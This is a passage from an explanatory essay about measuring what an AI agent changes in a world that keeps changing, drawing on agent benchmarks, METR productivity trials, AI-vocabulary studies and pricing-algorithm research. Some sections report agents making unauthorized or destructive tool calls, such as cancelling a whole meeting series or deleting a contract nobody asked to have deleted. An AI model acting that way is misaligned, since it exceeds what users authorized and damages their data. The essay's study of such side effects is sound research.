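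SpaceX reduces this danger by acting early to make it safer to do nothing later. It releases new satellites at an altitude of around 300 kilometres, where drag soon removes any that fail, and screens them before they climb. It also brings satellites down while they still work if it expects them to become unreliable.

Nobody has observed the world that the CRASH Clock describes. The only crash between two satellites happened in 2009, when a US Iridium satellite hit a defunct Russian one. The severe solar storm of May 2024 did not test the Clock either, because satellites were still manoeuvring. Thiele and colleagues note that nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, mainly to make up for the extra drag, and that this made collisions harder to predict. As a rough check, the team compares its formula with SpaceX's records. The formula predicts that a Starlink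 satellite would pass within a kilometre of another object every 47 seconds if nobody manoeuvred, while Starlink made one avoidance manoeuvre every 1.8 minutes. But satellites manoeuvre according to the risk, not at a fixed distance, so the comparison is weak evidence for the Clock's value.

There is also more than one uncontrolled world to consider. If every operator stopped today, the satellites would still be in dense bands that exist only because their operators put them there and hold them in place. There would be no satellites at all if nobody had ever launched anything. Thiele and colleagues want people to keep this second world in mind, because each generation tends to accept the conditions it grew up with as normal. It is a good reference for how much people have changed low orbit, but it doesn't show what will happen if an operator's satellites stop tomorrow. The only direct way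 to find out would be to stop them all, and a collision would add debris that changed the passive dynamics for any later test.

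## Software agents in apps and services that change by themselves

An inbox, a price list or a web service can change while an agent is still deciding what to do, and physics can't forecast these changes as it can the drift of an object in orbit. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur et al., 2026) describes the cycle most language-model agents follow: read, think, reply or call a tool, and repeat. A tool is a function in other software that the model can use, such as one that sends an email. If a message arrives during the thinking step, the agent doesn't see it until the next round.

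Most tests freeze the world while the agent thinks, so nothing it has read goes out of date, however long it takes. Freezing also makes the baseline look easy. If only the agent can change anything, it caused every difference from the starting state, so the starting-state baseline that failed in the Sushi world works here. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, call this kind of setting a "clean interface" and argue that tests in it often overestimate how ready agents are for real use.

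### A phone that keeps receiving messages

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which time keeps passing while the agent works. The agent uses a simulated phone with 101 tools and twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, shopping and cabs. Each phone belongs to an invented user and holds between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens (word fragments) of data. People wrote 800 scenarios, and noisier or multi-agent variants of some bring the total to 1,120.

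A scenario consists of a starting state and a graph of events, in which each event occurs once the events leading to it have occurred, sometimes after a set delay. Independent events follow only from the user's request, so they occur on schedule whatever the agent does. Dependent events, such as a reply to the agent's email, follow from the agent's actions. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to message each colleague they are meeting that day to find out who is ordering the cab. If nobody has answered after three minutes, the agent should order one itself. The simulated clock advances while the model generates text, so an agent that takes too long to generate its output acts too late.

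A checking program compares the agent's writes, meaning the tool calls that change something, with a minimal list prepared by the scenario's author. The agent can make any number of reads, but a single extra write fails the scenario. Fixed values such as an email's ID must match exactly, while a language model judges free text. Writes must also come in a workable order, and timed ones must happen no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The program's verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 450 hand-labelled runs.

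The paper appeared in February 2026, and the models in the table date from 2025. The figures are percentages of scenarios solved. "Adaptability" covers scenarios where the agent must revise its plan after a dependent event.

| Model | All scenarios | Adaptability | Time-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 42.1 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 |
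| Kimi K2 | 20.1 | 24.0 | 0.8 |

Much stronger models have since replaced these, so their total scores are a poor guide to current agents. The effect of the clock is more informative. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the models generated text, GPT-5's score on the time-sensitive scenarios rose from 0 to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. A test that always paused the environment during text generation would have given only the higher scores.

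### Tool servers, week by week

In most Gaia2 scenarios the messages change but the tools stay the same. Real tools change too, as *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server offers a set of tools, each with a description that the model reads before deciding which to call.

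Every week for three months, the team tested 1,869 servers that other people host online. Of these, 72.7% worked in the first week and 52.0% in the twelfth. That is equivalent to losing 28% of the servers that worked at the start, or about 3% per week. Rejected requests and internal errors caused most of the decline, and the team attributes both to updates that made pieces of software incompatible.

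The team also followed 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The most common changes across versions were reworded tool descriptions and new tools.

Liu and colleagues tested how agents handle changing tools by having a language model update 123 servers with 1,272 tools over five rounds, as a developer might. Twelve models attempted the same 201 tasks with the original tools and again after three and five rounds. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered the score by almost a point on average, but removing one lowered it by only 0.13.

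Even a harmless-looking update can mislead an agent. In one task, the agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool, it searched by city name and found them all. After an update, the tool's description also mentioned station codes and how to look them up. The agent then searched between just two stations and missed the other trains, although searching by city name would still have worked.

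As a check on these artificial updates, the team ran 86 of the tasks on old versions of real servers. The three models scored 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. This only partly supports the main result, because the comparison moves from newer versions to older ones, which may lack features that the tasks need.

### Rules that change without notice

In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the rules change without notice, and the agent has no new description to read. Each of the 256 episodes gives the agent a series of cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. Each case is a set of numbers, and the agent picks one of four actions, ranging from mildest to strongest. In a cybersecurity episode, the numbers might describe a login, and the actions might range from ignoring it to blocking the account. A hidden rule determines which action is best.

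The agent can probe at any time by inventing a case and seeing how well each action would have done. At some point, a different factor replaces one of those that matter, and another of them starts to work in the opposite direction. The agent has to notice these changes from its probes or from worse results. Once a case is completed, the agent can see only its score.

The table gives results for six of the eight models. An accuracy of 0 corresponds to random choices and 100 to the best possible ones. "Change identified" measures how accurately the agent could describe what had changed in the rule.

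| Model | Accuracy | Change identified (%) | Different probes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | 5 |

When the rule stayed the same throughout, accuracy was 6.2 points higher on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points, while GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing. The weakest models gained less than a point, since they had hardly learned the first rule. Keeping the completed cases in view raised accuracy more, by 9.4 points on average, which suggests that agents are better at using evidence than at collecting it.

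These agents could probe the world without affecting it, an advantage that deployed agents usually lack. An agent in a live system often has to act on the system to learn how it responds, so it has more reason to keep relying on an old rule.

### Results that arrive after the task has changed

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to subagents, which work in parallel and report back. Each report describes the world as it was when the subagent looked. For example, one subagent might report that a program passes its tests, and another might then change the program. The first report would then be out of date, but nothing in it would show this.

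*Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) adapts 200 tasks to study such cases, 25 for each of eight kinds. In one task, an older offer arrives after the main agent has negotiated a purchase and saved an agreement at $42. In others, a report arrives twice or a subagent fails. A controller holds each report until the task has reached the right point, so every agent faces the same kind of conflict.

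Half of the score depends on whether the agent makes the necessary changes, keeps work that is still valid, avoids forbidden changes and repeats any necessary checks. The other half depends on the final result. Across nine models, scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5, out of 100. Average scores were lowest for duplicate reports (8.6) and failed subagents (12.2). Some of these scores were low because agents that finished before the report arrived received a zero.

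All nine models also completed fewer tasks when reports arrived one at a time than when they arrived together at the end (an average of 26.0% versus 29.7%). Telling an agent to rebuild its plan after every report raised the response score by only about three points in the three models tested. Part of the difficulty is recognizing when a report requires no change.

### Running the same world without the agent

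Zeng and colleagues also showed how to isolate an effect in software. They saved the complete state of a task just before a report arrived, then continued from it in two ways. In one, the model saw the report and responded. In the other, they replayed what the same model had done without seeing the report. The three models they tried scored 19.2 to 39.7 with the report and 3.7 to 16.1 without it. Both versions start from the same state, so the difference comes from the report, apart from randomness in the model's output.

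The same method can isolate an agent's effect. As in the gridworlds, the agent's run is compared with a run of no-ops, which here must cover the same amount of simulated time. Froger and colleagues score their agents differently, but their simulator would allow this comparison because it always runs the same way from a given starting state and random seed. Suppose a user asks an agent to invite a friend, Kaida, to view a flat, and meanwhile a colleague moves a meeting and two advertisements arrive.

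| Item | At the start | End of the idle run | End of the agent's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team meeting | Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Emails in the inbox | 40 | 42 | 42 |
| Invitation to Kaida | None | None | Sent |
| Kaida's reply by chat | None | None | Received |
| Old rental contract | Saved | Saved | Deleted |

Five things have changed since the starting state. Two of them also happened in the idle run, so they would have happened without the agent. The agent caused the other three, including Kaida's reply, which would not have been sent without the invitation, and the deletion, which nobody requested.

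The comparison depends on how the author scripts the events. In some Gaia2 scenarios, an event unrelated to the agent's work occurs only after the agent reports to the user. It would never occur in an idle run, so the comparison would wrongly count it as the agent's effect. A real user would also probably invite Kaida if the agent failed to, but the simulated user doesn't. Comparing against an idle run therefore tends to exaggerate the agent's effect.

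This method produces a list of differences, which is harder to turn into a KL divergence. In a world without randomness, the passive dynamics allow only one next state, so any change the agent makes has an infinite control cost. Running the simulator with many random seeds would produce a range of possible inboxes, but the idle user's account would never send an invitation in any of them. Getting a finite control cost requires an estimate of how often people take such actions themselves.

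### Counting the side effects of tool calls

Recent tests of side effects also replay an agent's actions, but in worlds where only the agent changes anything. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the writes the user has authorized. The team replays the agent's successful writes on the starting state to see whether those writes achieve the goal, then flags any that are not on the list. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series might also cancel the whole series.

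Across eleven models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorized write, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among runs that achieved the goal, the rate was 12.8%. Much of that 12.8% comes from tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and any write counts as a violation. Without those tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%.

Checking whether an agent's changes were authorized does not measure how they differ from what would have happened without the agent. An authorized email can have large effects, and an unauthorized change might have happened anyway. Replaying writes on the starting state also works only because nothing else changes in these offices. In a changing office, the replay would have to include everyone else's changes in the right order.

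In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) start from a widely used test of tool calls that checks only the final state, so an agent that deletes a file and then recreates it gets the same score as one that never touched it. They ran each of the test's 128 functions in the simulator and compared the state before and after, ignoring details such as random-number generators and a clock reading. They found that 79 functions only read and 49 write. Two people and two language models then judged which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. The final list has 24 destructive functions.

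With this list, Kovalenko and Redchych can rescore old runs by counting destructive calls that the task did not require. Rescoring barely changed the ranking of eleven open models, but the top model lost 14.5 points. Labeling the destructive functions made no measurable difference for the eight models tested with labels.

Both tests treat reading as harmless, but Zhang (2026) points out in *Seen Is Set in Stone* that a read receipt tells the sender that someone has seen the message. In Zhang's invented worlds, opening certain records removes an option that the agent may need later. Four of the five models tested opened these records in roughly a quarter to three quarters of episodes. For three of those four, attaching a short reminder to every record prevented most of the mistakes. A full account of an agent's effects would therefore have to include what it reads.

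### Why a live service cannot run twice

Nobody can return the live internet to the state it was in before an agent acted. If an agent buys the last two seats on a train, then to observe the world without the purchase, someone would have to return the seats and undo the decisions of everyone who saw that the train was full. A company can copy its own database and run the copy with the agent switched off, but the copy has no customers, so the company can't observe what they would have done without the agent.

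The company could replay a recording of its customers' messages. This works for messages that customers would have sent anyway, but not for complaints about the agent's mistakes or orders that its discount attracted. Counterfactual world models could estimate some of the missing reactions, but only if people have not already adapted to the agent.

Other parties may also be AI systems whose output varies from run to run, which is a problem even in simulators. The subagents in Zeng and colleagues' two delivery modes ran independently and could produce different reports, so some of the gap in task success may be due to chance. Researchers can average over many runs in a simulator, but a live service runs only once and its users remember what happened.

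A company can still switch the agent off for randomly chosen cases, as researchers did with social media feeds. Comparing these cases with the rest gives the agent's average effect under the others-continue baseline, unless the two groups affect each other, for example by competing for the same stock or support staff.

### Separate forecasts for different speeds of change

The best estimation window depends on how fast the drift is, so no single window suits both an inbox that changes every few minutes and a tool that changes every few months. A practical baseline for an open-ended deployment could use three forecasts, each with its own schedule and a threshold beyond which the agent stops trusting it. The thresholds below are examples.

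| Forecast | Evidence | Update | Stop trusting it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast events, such as messages, orders and prices | Recent logs | Every hour | An hour's count is one that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 hours |
| Slow changes to tools, permissions and policies | Saved descriptions and test calls with known answers | Description before each use, test calls every few days | A description or test result changes, or the estimated chance of an unnoticed failure passes 10% |
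| Reactions of people and other agents | Comparisons with cases in which the agent did not act | Once there are enough cases | Another party replaces its system, or the agent's own model or behaviour changes |

If an inbox receives an average of four emails an hour at random times, there is an 18% chance that at least one arrives while the agent thinks for three minutes. Twelve or more would arrive in one hour by chance about once in 1,100 hours, so a count that high probably means the hourly forecast has failed. Real messages come in bursts, so the threshold for rejecting the forecast should come from the logs rather than from a formula that assumes random arrivals.

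For slow changes, the MCP measurements give a rough estimate of how long an agent can rely on its tools before checking them again. If each working server has a 3% chance of failing each week, independently of the others, an agent that relies on five servers has about a 10% chance of at least one failure within five days, 14% within a week and 46% within four weeks. Checking a tool's description before each use catches announced changes sooner, and test calls can reveal some changes that the description doesn't mention.

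Forecasts of how people react to an agent's actions are the hardest to keep up to date. Suppose an agent sends payment reminders that raise the share of customers who pay within a week from 10% to 15%. To detect this difference reliably, the company needs about 700 customers who get a reminder and 700 who don't, which takes 70 days at 20 customers a day. By then, some customers may have started using their own agents to handle bills, so the forecast needs a wide margin of error even when it is new.

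The three forecasts combine into passive dynamics by multiplication:

p(next state) = S(rules) × F(fast events | rules) × R(reactions | no action now, rules)

Here S is the probability of each possible set of rules, F the forecast of fast events under those rules, and R the forecast of reactions if the agent takes a no-op. This assumes that once the rules are known, fast events and reactions are independent. A flash sale that sets off several pricing bots would break the assumption.

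If the controlled world factors in the same way, the control cost splits into a sum with one term per forecast. Any part that the agent cannot affect cancels out, as the weather did for the car. When a forecast expires, the designers can drop its term and keep the others. If they kept the expired term, the agent would have a reason to undo other people's changes, but stopping the agent altogether may be unsafe. As a compromise, they can limit the agent to reversible writes, and require confirmation for anything destructive, until the forecast is current again.

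Nobody has tested this design as a whole. Gaia2 tests whether agents respond to fast events in time, but not whether anyone can forecast those events. For slow changes, Liu and colleagues measured how quickly servers stop working, and Wang and colleagues tested whether agents notice a hidden change. Neither team tested an expiry date. Companies routinely run randomized comparisons, but none of these studies used one to measure how people or other agents react to an AI agent.

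Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game comes closest to testing changes at several speeds at once. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door. Hazards can spread at every step, conditions such as the weather change every 25 steps, and the agent jumps to another square every 50. At step 100, the agent's actions can become less reliable or use more energy. With all these changes active, GPT-5.2 won 48% of games on a six-by-six grid and 26% on a ten-by-ten grid, while Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. However, the changes in conditions, the jumps and the changes to the agent's actions follow a fixed schedule, and no other players react to what the agent does.

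## Work, writing and prices: when AI has changed the comparison group

To find out how people react to an agent, a company has to compare people the agent has reached with people it has not. People in the second group become scarce as AI spreads. They may use another AI assistant, pick up phrases from text that other people's assistants wrote, or buy from a shop that matches an algorithm's prices. Researchers who study software development, writing and petrol prices have already encountered this problem.

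### Developers who don't want to work without AI

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined the tasks before the toss, the two sets differed only by chance, and the tasks without AI could serve as the baseline.

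The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still shows how badly people can judge what they would have done without AI.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) announced in February that the results were unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One left out tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

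Suppose a developer has twenty tasks. Ten take four hours without AI and one hour with it, and the other ten take two hours either way. AI halves the total time, from 60 hours to 30. If the developer withholds five of the tasks that AI shortens, the trial will show a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds all ten, it will show no saving. Random assignment is still fair in these cases, but it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

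Unfinished work probably biases the result in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true saving was probably larger. So a comparison that worked in the spring of 2025 was already failing in a trial that began that August.

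### An older model as the control group

The newest estimate avoids the problem by giving AI to everyone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

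Participants can't withhold tasks in this design, and none of them has to give up AI. But the trial only compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it can't measure how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 work twice as fast on this task as people without AI, then people with Fable 5 work 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 makes no difference, people with Fable 5 work 1.8 times as fast.

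An organization's own past can also substitute for a control group, but this assumes that the old pace would have continued. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. The team ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

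Researchers can also ask people to estimate how their work would have gone without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but without AI nobody would have built it. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, reported the smallest gains in value.

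Epoch AI, a research group, had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool. This method scales well, but like the dashboard, it estimates the time needed to reproduce the work, not what the engineer would have done in a world without AI.

### Estimating AI use from word counts

For writing, the baseline is usually archived text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which is almost certainly free of its influence. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), uses 1.2 million papers to estimate how many authors had help from a large language model (LLM). It relies on 379 words that became more common after 2022 and could appear in a paper on any topic, such as "these", "potential" and "delves".

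For each word, the team fits a straight line to its frequency from 2018 to 2022 and extends the line to later years. By this estimate, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025 without language models. In fact, 50% did. The difference of 17 percentage points is a lower bound on AI use, but a loose one, because AI also edits abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. If β is the share of abstracts written with AI, then

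q = (1 − β) p + β p_AI

Here q is the observed frequency of the word, p its frequency in abstracts written without AI, and p_AI its frequency in those written with AI. Nobody can observe p_AI directly, but it can't exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

For the word "these", the lower bound is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. The team then counts papers that contain at least one word from a larger set. If nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, p_AI is close to 1 and the bound is close to the true share. On simulated data, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

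| Period | Biomedical papers with signs of AI assistance |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 19% |
| 2024 | 52% |
| 2025 | 77% |
| December 2025 | 89% |

These figures count a paper if AI helped with any part of it. In random passages of 255 words, the share in December 2025 was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

The web as a whole has changed less. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply AI detectors to 5.1 million archived pages and estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as small local businesses' sites.

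### When people adopt the same words, or avoid them

These estimates depend on p, the frequency of a word in text written without AI. Estimating p with a straight line assumes that people's own habits kept changing as they did from 2018 to 2022. The lower bound on AI use falls from 25% to 17% if people who write without AI have picked up "these" from what they read and now use it in 40% of their abstracts, and rises to 31% if they have started to avoid the word and use it in only 28%.

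Estimates based on a large set of words are less sensitive to changes in how people write. Suppose 50% of papers written without AI would contain no word from the set, but only 5.5% of actual papers contain none. The estimated share of papers written with AI is then 1 − 5.5/50, or 89%. If human habits have changed and the 50% should be 40%, the estimate falls only to 86%.

There is evidence that speaking habits have changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in its text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* compares each word with a synthetic control made from other words whose frequency had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and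 technology podcasts than its control. In the last six months of the data, it was 15% less common than its control.

The control words must be ones that ChatGPT has not affected, so the team matches words by past frequency rather than meaning. "Explore" would be a poor control for "delve", because if speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", the fall in "explore" would count as a further rise in "delve".

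The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This shows that a short conversation can change someone's choice of words, at least for a few minutes.

Other evidence suggests a smaller change in everyday speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that unscripted speech had moved towards AI's vocabulary only moderately, and only for some words, with no significant rise in "delve". It also notes that models may amplify words that were already becoming more popular, which would make their influence harder to separate from ordinary language change.

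The best-known markers of AI use in writing soon lost their value. According to Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, "delve" and "intricate" became less common in the abstracts of scientific papers from April 2024, just after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think authors were removing the suspicious words while still using AI. They argue that the decline began too early to be explained by a new model released in May, as others had proposed.

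But new models complicate the estimates. *Beyond Via* (2026) treats published text as a mixture of human writing and the output of many models and prompts, each with its own preferred words. Each additional model adds another share that researchers have to estimate from the same word counts. Yakura and colleagues say the conditions for their study lasted only about 18 months, when most users talked to one model with unusually distinctive output.

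Holzwarth and colleagues accept that their straight line becomes less trustworthy each year, but they expect people's own vocabulary to change more slowly and by less than AI editing changes the text. In surveys, most researchers report using AI to write, which supports the paper's overall figure. But by the end of 2025, only about one in nine biomedical papers showed no sign of AI assistance, so there is little new text for checking how people write without it.

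### Petrol stations and their rivals

The clearest evidence that an effect can depend on the comparison group comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, before today's language models. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between price and costs. They didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software became widely available.

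Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because a price war has already cut its margins. The team therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each station, reasoning that a national decision is unlikely to depend on conditions in one town.

In their 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues report that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. This pattern fits software that weakens competition between stations. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, those without competitors should have gained too.

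A trial at one station would have found no effect, so a regulator relying on it would have approved software that raised margins by 28% once the rival bought it too. The first station to adopt appears to have changed nothing, and the second appears to have caused the whole increase. Once both have adopted, the others-continue baseline attributes the full 28% to each, assuming that margins return to normal if either stops. The attributed effects then add up to twice the joint effect, whereas those of the two agents tilting the same coin added up to less than the joint effect.

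Not all of the more recent studies find higher prices. In laboratory experiments, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let participants choose whether to use a pricing algorithm and found only limited evidence that this increased collusion. It suggests that this may be a lower bound, since firms would adopt an algorithm more readily if they expected it to be profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds lower prices in markets where many sellers use algorithms and customers find it hard to compare products. Its explanation is that the algorithms also learn to bid less for advertisements, which reduces sellers' costs. Because the effect of pricing software varies between markets, an estimate from German petrol stations can't simply serve as the baseline elsewhere.

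A court in California may soon need such a baseline. According to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accuse petrol stations of raising prices through a common algorithm, and say that market forces such as the conflict with Iran can't explain the increase. Testing this claim requires an estimate of what petrol would have cost without the software. Stations that never bought it are a doubtful comparison, because they may have raised their prices when their competitors did. Prices from before the software was in use avoid this problem, but oil costs were different then.

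### How spillover breaks each comparison

The German study relied on stations adopting the technology at different times, which lets researchers use late adopters as a baseline for early ones. Researchers must assume that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the technology, and that it doesn't affect late adopters until they adopt it.

Suppose three offices of an insurance company each process 100 claims a week, and that this number would rise by 2 each quarter without AI. An AI assistant adds 10. Office A gets it in the first quarter, office B in the second and office C in the third. The table compares A with C in two cases. In the first, C works in isolation. In the second, C copies templates that A's assistant produced, which adds 3 claims in the first quarter and 6 in the second.

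| Quarter | Office A | Office C, isolated | Measured effect | Office C, copying A | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 102 | 10 | 105 | 7 |
| 2 | 114 | 104 | 10 | 110 | 4 |
| 3 | 116 | 116 | 0 | 116 | 0 |

The copying is an example of spillover, an effect of the technology on people who don't have it. It makes the assistant look less useful even though the company is processing more claims. In the third quarter, the comparison shows no effect in either case, because every office has the assistant.

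Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If office A used its assistant to take easy claims from office C, C's results would fall while A's rose, and the difference between the two offices would count those claims twice.

Parallel trends are hard to verify, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) does this for 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. Words that AI overuses rose about 14% above their earlier trend. Among 1,000 control lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, the largest rise was about 7%. On the third of sites where users edited answers least, the AI words rose about 29% relative to such controls, while on the most heavily edited third they didn't rise. Both groups of sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT. However, Liu can't observe who used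 AI, so the heavily edited sites can't be treated as free of it.

A holdout group is a set of people whom researchers choose at random to go without the technology, as in the experiments with social media feeds. Researchers then don't have to assume parallel trends, but the group must not use the technology or be affected by people who do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone with an internet connection can find a chatbot. The experts suggested giving the control group restricted laptops, keeping the groups apart, and holding an "amnesty" after the trial for people to admit they used AI. These measures address cheating better than indirect influence, since a restricted laptop can't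 stop someone from picking up an AI phrase from a podcast.

Researchers can reduce this indirect influence by assigning whole towns, companies or markets instead of individuals. The comparison of German towns where both stations adopted with towns where neither did also treats each town as a unit, though without random assignment. It includes the stations' effects on each other, but it needs many separate markets, and a national supplier or a shared website can connect them.

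Later AI use cannot change an archive from 2021, but researchers who use one as a baseline must assume that it still describes what people would do today without AI. Visokay and colleagues use pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors mistake human writing for AI text. Suppose a detector flags 2% of those old pages, 90% of AI text, and 24% of today's pages. The corrected share of AI text is (24 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 25%. But if spillover has led people to write more like AI, so that the detector now flags 6% of human pages, the true share is (24 − 6)/(90 − 6), or about 21%. The team's model allows for changes in the detectors' errors after 2022, but no archive can show how large those changes are.

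### Using today's world as the baseline

One reply is that a world without AI no longer matters, because a company considering another agent can choose only between today's world with the agent and today's world without it. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed made a similar point about trials, since any control group has some technology. Programmers, for example, had autocomplete before they had AI assistants. Today's world is also much easier to observe, as METR's comparison of two models shows.

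This is a good argument when the question is what one more agent will change. But using today's world as the baseline for AI's total effect leaves out everything AI did before the measurement began. If three successive models each make people 1.8 times as productive as the one before, each is credited with a factor of 1.8, though together they have raised productivity 5.8 times. Harmful changes can build up in the same way, which one of the experts called a "boiling frog" problem. In a town where both petrol stations already use pricing software, a new program that keeps margins 28% too high would incur no control cost, because high margins are already part of the town's passive dynamics.

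A baseline without AI would count those margins, but it can miss harm to people who now depend on AI. Suppose a clinic has come to rely on AI translation to talk to its patients. An agent that disables the translation brings the clinic closer to how it worked in 2021. If that year is the baseline, the agent receives no penalty for the harm and may reduce its total penalty. As with the nobody-acts baseline, someone must also divide the combined penalty, in this case between the new agent and earlier systems.

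A compromise is to keep one old model as a permanent control. If METR compared every new model with Opus 4.6 on the same task, the results would show the total gain since Opus 4.6. Paskov and colleagues recommend preserving access to fixed versions of models, though mainly so that a system doesn't change during a trial. The comparison would still miss changes that came before Opus 4.6. Its users would also change as they became more skilled with AI in general. And in a few years, developers may be as unwilling to work with Opus 4.6 as they now are to work without AI.
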